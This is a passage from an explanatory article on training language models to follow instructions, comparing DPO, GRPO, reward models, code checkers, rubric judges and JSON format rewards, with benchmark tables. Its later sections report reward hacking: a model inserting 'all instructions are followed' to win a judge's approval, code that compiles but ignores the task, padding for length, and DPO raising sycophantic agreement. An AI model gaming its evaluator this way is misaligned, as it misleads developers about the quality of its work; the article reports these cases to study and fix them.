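In its usual form, DPO also removes the need to sample responses during training. Developers collect the pairs once, and training only has to compute how probable each response is under the new model and the old one, which reduces the compute needed. However, the loss depends on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely still. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also notes that no theory guarantees that a lower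 DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

### Two separate choices

Developers choose how to judge which response is better and, separately, how to train the model on those judgments. People often treat these as a single choice when they contrast DPO with RLVR, but a checker can sort responses into pairs for DPO just as a person can.

*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) built preference pairs with a method called AutoIF. A language model writes constraints, checkers for them and test cases for the checkers, and AutoIF discards any checker that gets half or more of its test cases wrong. In each pair, the chosen response passes more than half of the checkers for its constraint, and the rejected response passes none.

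| | Online reinforcement learning | Offline training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferences decide** | RLHF, as for the Nemotron-Cascade models | DPO on preferred and rejected responses, as in the second stage of Tülu 3 |
| **A checker decides** | IF-RLVR | DPO on pairs that a checker has sorted, as in AutoIF |

If most people pick Response A, both methods in the top row make the four-bullet answer more likely. Both methods in the bottom row make the three-bullet answer more likely instead. The row determines what the model learns, and the column affects how well it learns it.

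The top row could also favour B. If the people making the comparisons count bullet points carefully, a good reward model will learn to penalise the fourth one. But the model gives a single score for the whole response, so a strong answer can make up for a broken constraint. The checker, by contrast, does not assess the advice at all, so three bullet points recommending bleach would pass.

### Cost, and what a score means

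A checker, once written, works on any number of prompts, but preference-based training needs a new judgement for every pair of responses. These judgements are expensive to collect from people, and developers now often use language models instead. *Olmo 3* describes a shortcut that needs no judge. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team took one response from Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and assumed that the larger model's was better.

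Reward models also take computing time, because they must score every sampled response. Nemotron-Cascade's reward model is nine times the size of the smallest model trained with it.

A checker's verdict, such as whether a response has three bullet points, can be interpreted on its own, but a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Adding 100 to the scores of both A and B would leave the predicted preference probability at 82%.

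A checker gives GRPO no training signal when every response in a group fails or every one passes, but a reward model still ranks them. If all eight responses to the houseplant prompt had four bullet points, training with a reward model would teach the model to write better four-bullet answers. A reward model's score also has no maximum, so training can keep raising it long after the responses have stopped improving.

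### Typical failures

Preference training often makes responses longer. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B against a standard reward model, its responses generally grew as it exploited the reward model's bias towards length, so they divided the reward by length when choosing which saved version of the model to keep. According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, smaller reward models also tended to score responses more on style than on overall quality, which is one reason the team used a large one.

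These biases depend on the set-up. RLHF made the Nemotron-Cascade models less verbose. The team capped responses at 12,000 tokens, and the reward model gave low scores to those that reached the cap before finishing.

Preferences can also favour agreement with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B agreed with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and remained high after RLVR.

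Checkers have the opposite problem, because they reward a response for complying with the instructions even if it is otherwise poor. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that, in early experiments, training with a checker alone undid some of the improvement from RLHF.

### DPO against GRPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two approaches in the table using the same checkers for both. They wrote prompts with up to five constraints each and collected responses from five models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 72B. For each prompt, they paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one, which gave them 31,751 pairs. They then trained Tülu 3 8B with either DPO on these pairs or GRPO on the same prompts. They ran each method from two starting points, the SFT model and the SFT model after preference training.

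| Starting point | IFEval: DPO | IFEval: GRPO | IFBench: DPO | IFBench: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 76.9 | 85.8 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and preference training | 79.7 | 89.7 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scores higher than DPO in all four comparisons. The margins on IFEval are large, at 9 and 10 points, but those on IFBench are only about ten and four prompts out of 300. The second starting model scored 81.1 on IFEval before this training, so DPO on the pairs may have made it slightly worse, unless the scoring mode differs.

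The test has a serious confound because DPO and GRPO differed in more than their loss formulas. DPO trained on responses that other models had written in advance, while GRPO trained on many more responses, which the model itself generated throughout training. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

The pairs were also skewed towards easy prompts. The five models met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of prompts, and mostly succeeded on the same ones. Of the fully compliant responses, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. A prompt that every model fails can't yield a pair. This may also have held back GRPO, which reached only 30.6 on IFBench here, compared with 44.6 in the main IF-RLVR run from the same starting model.

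### Is it the formula or the samples?

Lanchantin and colleagues removed much of this confound, though they studied maths and chat instead of constraints. Every method started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and learned from that model's own responses. In offline DPO, the model wrote all the responses before training. In online DPO, the latest version of the model wrote new ones for each update, as in GRPO. Semi-online DPO refreshed the model that wrote the responses only every few updates.

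The maths reward came from checking the final answer, while the chat reward came from a reward model. AlpacaEval measured chat performance by how often a judge preferred the model's response to a fixed baseline model's, with a correction for length.

| | Start | Offline DPO | Semi-online DPO (every 10 updates) | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (Math500) | 47.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
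| Chat (AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge) | 32.0 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 59.1 |

Online DPO does about as well as GRPO, and both clearly beat offline DPO. Training on fresh responses from the current model evidently matters more than the choice of training objective, whether a checker or preferences are used to judge the responses. If the same holds for constraints, much of GRPO's lead in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment comes from using fresh responses, and online DPO with a checker would have nearly matched GRPO. Semi-online DPO would then be attractive, since the model that generates responses can write many in parallel between updates to its weights.

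The evidence on constraints is less consistent. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* compared offline DPO with a version in which the model being trained wrote the responses. On IFEval, Qwen2 7B scored 44.7 with offline DPO and 46.6 with its own responses. When GPT-4 produced the training data, the scores were nearly equal, at 59.3 and 59.5. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which sorted programs into pairs by running tests on them, found that a model's own programs worked 0.5 to 3.7 points better than another model's.

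A more recent result points the other way. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) change one constraint in a prompt at a time, for example by loosening it so that every response that met the old version also meets the new one. They use checkers to build preference pairs from responses to both versions. The responses came from DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model, in offline training and from the model being trained in online training. Qwen2.5 7B reached 90.7 on IFEval with offline DPO but only 76.9 with online DPO.

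These figures should be read with some caution, because Li and colleagues trained on 433 of IFEval's own prompts and tested on the other 108, so the gap amounts to only about 15 test prompts. But offline DPO also scored higher, by 82.2 to 75.0, when they trained on IFBench's training prompts instead. Offline DPO probably does better here because a much stronger model supplies correct responses that the smaller one would hardly ever write. Training on responses from another source can therefore help or hurt, depending on the source.

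GRPO doesn't always beat DPO either. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes plans for an agent to carry out. The agent succeeded 21% of the time when the planner was trained with DPO and 18% when it was trained with GRPO. According to the paper, this is because the planner only has to rank alternative plans, which is what DPO trains it to do.

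GRPO's advantage over offline DPO in Pyatkin and colleagues' set-up is well supported, but the reason for it has not been established. Nobody seems to have run offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO on constraints with the same model, prompts and checkers.

### What each stage adds

Most developers use both kinds of signal, one after the other. The table below shows this sequence for three models. The last stage of Olmo 3 also includes maths, code and chat, and the last stage shown for Nemotron-Cascade combines the checker with a reward model. ArenaHard is another chat benchmark judged by a language model.

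| Model | Benchmark | After SFT | After preference training | After RL with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| | AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| | AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B Thinking | IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 |
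| | IFBench | 23.2 | 23.9 | 42.1 |
| | ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 |

In Tülu 3, preference training accounts for 8.3 of the 9.6 points gained on IFEval. This may be partly because Lambert and colleagues included preference data made specifically for precise instruction following. The RLVR stage was also light by later standards.

The effects of the two methods differ more sharply in the two newer models. Preference training raised their chat scores and lowered their IFEval scores, and reinforcement learning with checkers then raised IFEval well above its level before preference training. In Olmo 3, IFEval fell during preference training even though the chosen responses came from a model that scores 87.4 on IFEval and the rejected ones from a model that scores 62.3, so on balance the pairs should have favoured compliance. Two responses of such different quality differ in dozens of ways,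 so a missed word limit can easily have little influence on what the model learns.

Nemotron-Cascade's IFEval score fell further, by 21 points. The team attributes this to a conflict between the qualities the reward model favours and IFEval's strict constraints, and to overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's. The IFBench score rose slightly, so compliance did not decline on every benchmark.

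The stages usually come in this order partly because reinforcement learning with checkers needs a model that sometimes succeeds, which the earlier stages supply. A later stage can also undo an earlier one. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team got much worse results when they put RLHF after the instruction-following stage. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar effect with chat and maths: a model trained on chat and then maths kept most of both gains, but one trained in the reverse order lost its maths gains.

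It's less clear that preference training helps compliance itself. Pyatkin and colleagues got a higher IFEval score with GRPO when the model had preference training first (89.7 compared with 85.8). In a similar test in *Olmo 3*, skipping DPO barely changed the IFEval score (82.8 without it, 82.3 with it). But the full sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR had the highest average over ten benchmarks, at 74.1, compared with 71.9 for RLVR straight after SFT and 72.7 for DPO without RLVR.

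Training on constraints after DPO remains common. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes 1,400 steps of training on constraints, starting from a model that had already been through DPO.

### The case for preferences

Most of what users want has no automatic checker. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm one can contain much the same advice, and nobody can write a Python function that identifies the kinder one, but most people could choose between them in seconds. Preference training needs only that choice, so developers turned to it for goals they couldn't define.

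In Tülu 3 8B, preference training raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, by 21 points, while RLVR raised it by one. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B on constraints without any SFT or preference training first. It beat Tülu 3 on both IFEval and IFBench, with scores of 87.8 and 53.7, but scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

Preference training can improve a model when imitating good responses does not. In *Olmo 3*, more SFT on the chosen responses from the preference data lowered a model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. The model had apparently learned all it could from imitating responses of that quality, but it could still learn from comparing them with worse ones.

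RLHF can even help on tasks that do have checkers. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that RLHF raised the 8B thinking model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 59.6 to 70.3, although the team had removed competitive programming prompts from the RLHF data. The team attributes the gain to less repetition and rambling, which left the model more room to finish its reasoning.

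## What if no program can check the instruction?

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of vaccines "for a ten-year-old, in under 100 words". A program can count the words, but it can't easily check whether a ten-year-old would understand the explanation. A readability formula based on word and sentence length would rate "A gene is a bit of DNA that codes for an RNA" as easy, though it would confuse most children. "Keep the tone formal" is no easier to check. A program can search for slang and contractions, but a chatty letter may contain neither.

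When no program can check an instruction, developers have a second language model read each response and judge whether it complies. People are too slow and expensive for this, since 22,000 prompts with 16 responses each come to about 350,000 responses.

### Code for some constraints, a judge for the rest

In VERIF, Peng and colleagues call the constraints that they check with code "hard" and all others, such as those on style and content, "soft". They use QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, to judge the soft constraints.

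To build their 22,000 prompts, they worked backwards from existing pairs of instructions and responses. A language model described constraints that each response already met, and the software added these to the instruction. Scripts set length limits based on each response's length. About 78% of the constraints were soft.

Before training, they tested three ways of picking which of two responses follows an instruction better. The test is also called IFBench but has nothing to do with Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark. The columns show accuracy in per cent, according to the kind of constraint that the worse response broke:

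| Method | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Guessing would pick the better response half the time, so a method presumably gets no credit when it scores both responses the same. The combination does best but still fails to pick the better response in two of every five pairs.

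Even so, training with this reward worked well. Multi-IF tests conversations in which constraints build up over three turns. FollowBench and CFBench cover a wide range of constraints, including soft ones.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | The same model after VERIF | Finished Tülu 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 7B after VERIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
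| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.3 | 54.0 | 51.2 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| FollowBench | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 61.0 |
| CFBench | 63.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |

Training for the final Tülu 3 model included DPO on about 271,000 preference pairs and its own RLVR stage. The model trained with VERIF scores higher than the final Tülu 3 on IFEval and Multi-IF, ties with it on CFBench, and scores slightly lower on FollowBench.

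When Peng and colleagues removed the language-model judge and rewarded only what code could check, the CFBench score fell to 59.0, below the model's starting score. Even the IFEval score reached only 74.7, although code can check every constraint in IFEval. Without the judge, most of the constraints in the training data went unchecked, so these results don't show that code is bad at checking hard constraints.

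Using QwQ-32B to judge every constraint, including the hard constraints it judges badly, gave 81.7 on IFEval and 70.0 on CFBench. An unreliable judge can evidently still be useful, probably because many of its errors cancel out over thousands of responses. But training can exploit errors that always favour the same kind of response, since those don't cancel out.

The judge is also slow. It needed eight GPUs and about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to imitate QwQ-32B's verdicts. This judge needed one GPU and 120 seconds per batch, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

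### Turning a request into a checklist

VERIF needs prompts that come with a list of constraints, which real requests rarely have. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues generate the list from the request. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat and had Qwen2.5-72B write a checklist of yes/no questions for each, creating a dataset called WildChecklists.

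Their preferred method starts by collecting answers from four smaller models. Qwen2.5-72B uses these to write a checklist of questions covering the ways an answer could fail, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the two questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation.

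The checklists then select pairs for preference training:

1. The model to be trained writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Qwen2.5-72B scores each response on each question from 0 to 100. It does so 25 times, and the software takes the average.
3. If code can settle a question exactly, such as whether a word appears, a program gives 0 or 100, and the software averages this with the judge's score.
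4. A weighted average over the questions gives each response its total.
5. The software keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question. The response with the higher total becomes the preferred one for DPO.

The method's name is reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), but the training itself is therefore offline DPO.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72B judge scoring responses without a checklist. They used each method to select training pairs for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. InFoBench is another test of detailed instructions, and the last two benchmarks test general chat.

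| Benchmark | Start | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Judge and code with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (prompt-level strict) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

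Only the checklist method improved all five scores, though its 0.1-point gain on IFEval amounts to less than one prompt. With loose scoring, the gain is 2.3 points. Skywork did best on both chat benchmarks and worst on IFEval and FollowBench, which fits the earlier finding that preference training can raise chat scores while lowering compliance.

The judge without a checklist lowered all five scores, so most of the benefit seems to come from splitting the request into questions rather than from using a large model as the judge. In the translation example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

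Scoring took 92 hours on eight GPUs, while training took about three hours. Taking five scores per question instead of 25 cut scoring time to 40 hours with similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Criteria from experts

A checklist can be accurate and still miss the point of a request. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to improve their Spanish and summarises, in fluent Spanish, an economics article they are reading. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, which would be too basic for this user. Avoiding such mistakes is the reason to pay experts to write the criteria.

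Experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics for *AdvancedIF*, a 1,645-prompt benchmark from Meta. Some prompts contain six or more instructions, covering tone, structure and length, among other things. Others test whether a model follows instructions from earlier in a conversation or from a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. A response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5, the best model tested in November 2025, was correct 77.9% of the time.

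Experts can't write rubrics for every training prompt, so the Meta team built a pipeline called RIFL (rubric-based instruction-following learning). They trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert rubrics to write new ones. They trained another copy as the judge, first to imitate about 5,000 human evaluations and then with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding it for each verdict that matched the human one.

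The team measured the judge's agreement with people by its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls with both missed and false detections. Training the judge raised the score from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. Training Maverick with this judge and the all-or-nothing reward raised its AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points. Maverick also gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, but only 0.1 on IFEval, where it already scored 89.9.

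Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. Their dataset, ComplexConstraints, has 75 public test prompts and 1,000 separate training prompts, mostly for professional writing and planning. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model on the public test, met every criterion on 40.4% of prompts.

An expert tests each criterion on the judge before it is used. The expert grades a sample response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the response to reverse the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion told a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The expert rewrote the criterion to specify repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables, which solved the problem.

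They then trained Qwen3 4B on about 900 prompts, with GPT-5 mini as the judge and the fraction of criteria met as the reward:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints, unseen prompts (criteria met) | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| AdvancedIF (all criteria met) | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| MultiChallenge | 41.1 | 51.2 |

On the unseen prompts, the small model nearly matched a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that had not received this training, which scored 73.9. These are large gains from so few prompts, but they come from a single training run. Mehta and colleagues describe AdvancedIF as independent of their data, though Surge supplied the experts for both. The MultiChallenge result is better evidence that the training generalizes, especially since every training prompt was a single message and MultiChallenge tests whole conversations.

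### How reliable are the judges?

*IF-RewardBench* compares judges with human labels on 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. Most are good at recognising constraints that a response meets. They are much worse at spotting violations, as these F1 scores show:

| Judge | F1 on violated constraints | Training method that used it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.628 | ComplexConstraints |
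| QwQ-32B | 0.455 | VERIF |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.251 | Checklist feedback |

The judges in the last two rows miss or misidentify many violations. The training methods that use them may suffer less than the table suggests, because VERIF checks hard constraints with code and checklist feedback averages 25 scores. Judges had the most trouble with constraints on style and on situation, such as playing a role, and code can't check those.

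Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, find the same weakness. They labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met, and judges more often mistook "partly met" for "met" than recognised it. Since 555 of the constraints were met, a judge that accepted everything would be right 85.0% of the time. The best of the seven judges reached 85.8%. A judge can therefore have high overall accuracy and still find almost no errors.

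Verdicts also vary between runs. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same responses, the share of constraints whose verdict changed at least once ranged from 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35% for Llama 3.2 3B. Taking a majority vote helps somewhat. In *IF-RewardBench*, using five votes instead of one raised the correlation between GLM-4.6's ranking of responses and the human ranking from 0.42 to 0.48.

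Other studies are more favourable. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 between GPT-4o mini and human experts on constraints about meaning and on business and legal constraints. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, also found that models can judge compliance reliably. Its test used answers labelled in advance as satisfying or violating a constraint, and these may be easier to judge than the borderline responses models produce in training.

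### New ways to game the reward

The same error rate in a judge matters more in training than in a benchmark, because training steers the model towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave those responses higher scores. The team added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against responses that break off early, and reports that this solved the problem.

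In one of their examples, the prompt asks for an invitation to a child's party with only five exclamation marks. The model trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, miscounted its exclamation marks in a long note, and then rewrote the invitation several times in the same response. The model trained with the improved judge wrote a clean invitation but used ten exclamation marks, an error that a one-line program would have caught.

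Viswanathan and colleagues had a similar problem when their models started to describe a response instead of writing it. They added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how such gaming develops during training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three leading models check the judge's verdicts. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to accept. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of these that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

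The wrongly accepted responses often met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The mix of these mistakes was similar for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

A stronger judge can't make up for a bad rubric. On medical questions, the three leading models compared the original model's responses with those of a model trained using a strong judge. They preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so the model learned to include more.

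Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that this kind of damage appears late in training. They trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the model's responses to a separate set of medical prompts. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell 22 points from its peak.

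Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. All responses to the same prompt face the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. With 50% ignored, Claude's average score late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. The method slows the gaming but doesn't stop it, since the science score still dropped 16 points from its peak.

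*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and watch how the model learns to exploit them.

These experiments used medical and science questions, where a rubric has to capture everything that makes an answer good. Instruction following may be less vulnerable, since the prompt states most of the criteria. Mehta and colleagues inspected a sample of responses from before and after training and saw no systematic loss of quality. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not measure quality with a second judge.

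### Between checkers and preferences

A rubric, like a checker, requires someone to state what a good response must do, and each criterion gets its own verdict. As with a reward model, the verdicts come from a language model that can be wrong.

| | Checker | Rubric with a judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Rules in code | Criteria in words | Choices between responses |
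| What it can cover | Whatever code can count or match | Whatever someone thinks to write down | Whatever influences people's choices |
| Typical weakness | Passes bad responses that follow the rule | Accepts half-met criteria and ignores unlisted faults | Can favour length and style over constraints |

The three can also be combined. VERIF, checklist feedback and the LIFT-Train dataset all use both code and a judge. The example of the invitation with ten exclamation marks suggests that developers should use the judge only for what code can't check.

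Rubrics are also easier to fix than reward models. When Meta's model started praising its own responses, the team could add a one-sentence criterion against self-praise. With a reward model, they would probably have had to collect new comparisons and retrain it.

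## How well does it work for JSON and other task formats?

Many developers need only one format, such as subtitles of a fixed width or JSON for a particular database, and can train a model on that format alone. These tasks often have known answers, so developers can check each response for both correct format and accuracy.

### Subtitles and laboratory code

In *REFF*, an early demonstration, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) assembled FormatBench, a set of ten tasks with 24,483 test items, and wrote a checker for each task. Before training, Llama 3 8B wrote dates and times in the required notation 99.4% of the time but got the first letters of an acrostic poem right only 1.7% of the time.

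The ReFF training method gives a response a reward of +1 if the checker accepts it and −1 if it doesn't. PPO then updates the model, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original.

One task is to break a transcript into subtitles, with at most 42 characters per line and two lines per block. The F1 score below measures how well the model's breaks match the reference subtitles.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Well-formed (%) | F1 |
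|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 47.3 |
| Checker, subtitles only | 95.0 | 46.4 |
| Checker, four tasks mixed | 100.0 | 40.9 |
| Checker, separate training prompts | 99.8 | 40.9 |
| SFT | 38.2 | 63.6 |
| SFT, then checker | 75.5 | 61.6 |

In the second and third rows, the model trained on the test prompts without seeing the answers. Compliance was just as high when it trained on separate prompts, so it had not simply memorised the test. But Yao and colleagues highlight the run with 95.0% compliance, which lost only 0.9 points of F1, while both runs with near-perfect compliance lost 6.4.

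SFT had the opposite effect. The model learned where to put good breaks, but most of its subtitles were still malformed. Adding the checker after SFT doubled compliance and lowered F1 by two points. This is probably the experiment's most useful result, although a quarter of the subtitles still broke the rules.

On two other tasks, training on the four-task mixture improved accuracy as well as compliance. When the model had to mark the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence, compliance rose from 84.8% to 99.7% and F1 from 88.3 to 93.1. When it had to use specified technical terms in a translation, compliance rose from 52.3% to 97.2%, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 32.2 to 35.3. A required term is usually the correct translation, so obeying the constraint brings the model closer to the right answer, whereas a 42-character limit gives much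 less guidance on where a good break should go.

Yao and colleagues also tried giving the untrained model the checker's error message and asking it to fix its response. This barely helped with subtitles (21.8% well-formed). When the model also wrote out its reasoning about the error, compliance reached 33.0%, but F1 fell to 21.8.

The fourth task was to turn a description of a chemical synthesis into XDL, a programming language for laboratory robots. The checker tested only whether the program compiled. Training on this task alone raised the pass rate from 13.3% to 52.6%, while training on the mixture raised it only to 14.8%. In an example that Yao and colleagues examined, the model trained only on this task had written a short, simple program that compiled but had nothing to do with the instructions. This kind of reward hacking can also happen with free text.

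They had not scored the quality of the XDL programs, because that takes expert knowledge, so the numbers alone would have made this look like a success. There was already a hint of the problem in the untrained models' results. Falcon 7B Instruct, which had the lowest average compliance of the ten models tested, passed the XDL checker 54.5% of the time, while GPT-3.5 passed only 5.5% of the time.

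### How to score JSON

JSON lends itself to finer rewards than +1 and −1, because a response can fail to parse, break the schema or contain false values.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for valid JSON with every required field and the right types, 0.5 for valid JSON that doesn't match the schema, and 0 for anything else. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) compares the response with a reference answer. Its reward is the average of the share of fields that match the reference and the ratio of the shorter JSON's length to the longer one's.

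Here is how both rewards would treat the earlier request for the builder of the first artificial ice rink and the year, if the reference answer is John Gamgee, 1876:

| Response | Three-level schema reward | Field match and length |
|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "John Gamgee", "year": 1876}` | 1 | 1 |
| `{"name": "John Gamgee", "year": "1876"}` | 0.5 | about 0.75 |
| `{"name": "Isaac Newton", "year": 12}` | 1 | about 0.5 |
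| The first response with "Here is the JSON:" in front | 0 | 0 |

The schema reward needs no reference answers, but it gives full credit to the Isaac Newton response. The field-match reward scores the Newton response below the Gamgee one, but it still gives about half credit to a response with every value wrong, only because the length is right.

Developers can also give partial credit for the field names. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) divides the number of names that appear in both the response and the schema by the number of distinct names that appear in either. If the schema has "name" and "year", a response with "name" and "date" gets a third of the credit, because one of the three names appears in both. A language-model judge scores the content separately and is told to ignore the formatting.

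Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, add up five parts with fixed weights:

| Part | Most it can add |
|---|---|
| The response parses as JSON | 1.0 |
| All required fields are present | 1.0 |
| The JSON is in a labelled code block | 0.4 |
| The content overlaps with the reference answer | 0.5 |
| The length is within limits | 0 (otherwise −0.01) |

A well-formed recipe with entirely wrong content would score 2.4 out of 2.9 points. Hu and Wu train with GRPO, which reduces this problem. Once every response in a group is valid and complete, the first three parts of the reward are the same for all of them and cancel out, so which response scores highest depends on content. Their training curves are consistent with this, since the reward for valid JSON rose mostly in the first 100 of 250 steps and the content reward rose afterwards.

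Both heavily weighted parts of the reward seem necessary. Without the reward for parsing, the share of valid JSON fell from 92.1% to 68.3%. Without the reward for required fields, 90.5% of responses still parsed, but structural accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.6%.

### Large schemas

Real schemas can be much longer than the two-field ice-rink example. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 40,706 schemas from GitHub and a public schema store, with an average length of nearly 36,000 characters. Their benchmark, SchemaBench, tests models on 3,746 of these. In some tests, the model can produce any content that fits the schema. In others, it must also follow a rule written in ordinary words, such as encoding a phrase in base64, or insert a string full of backslashes and quotation marks without breaking the JSON.

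Lu and colleagues wanted to use supervised fine-tuning but couldn't get enough correct examples, because neither automatic generators nor prompted models could reliably fill such complex schemas. They used reinforcement learning instead, which needs only a validator. Their validator rewards the share of tokens that are correct. If a response doesn't parse, it splits the response at the error and checks the pieces. A learned reward model adds a second score.

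They compared this training with SFT on the examples they did have, including about 62,000 from existing datasets. The middle four rows of the table show accuracy on maths and general-knowledge questions when the model must answer in JSON. The last row shows results from a test of calling software tools.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: start | SFT | RL | Llama 3.2 3B: start | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
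| SchemaBench compliance | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.9 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 85.6 | 63.8 | 88.0 | 35.4 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.8 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.0 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
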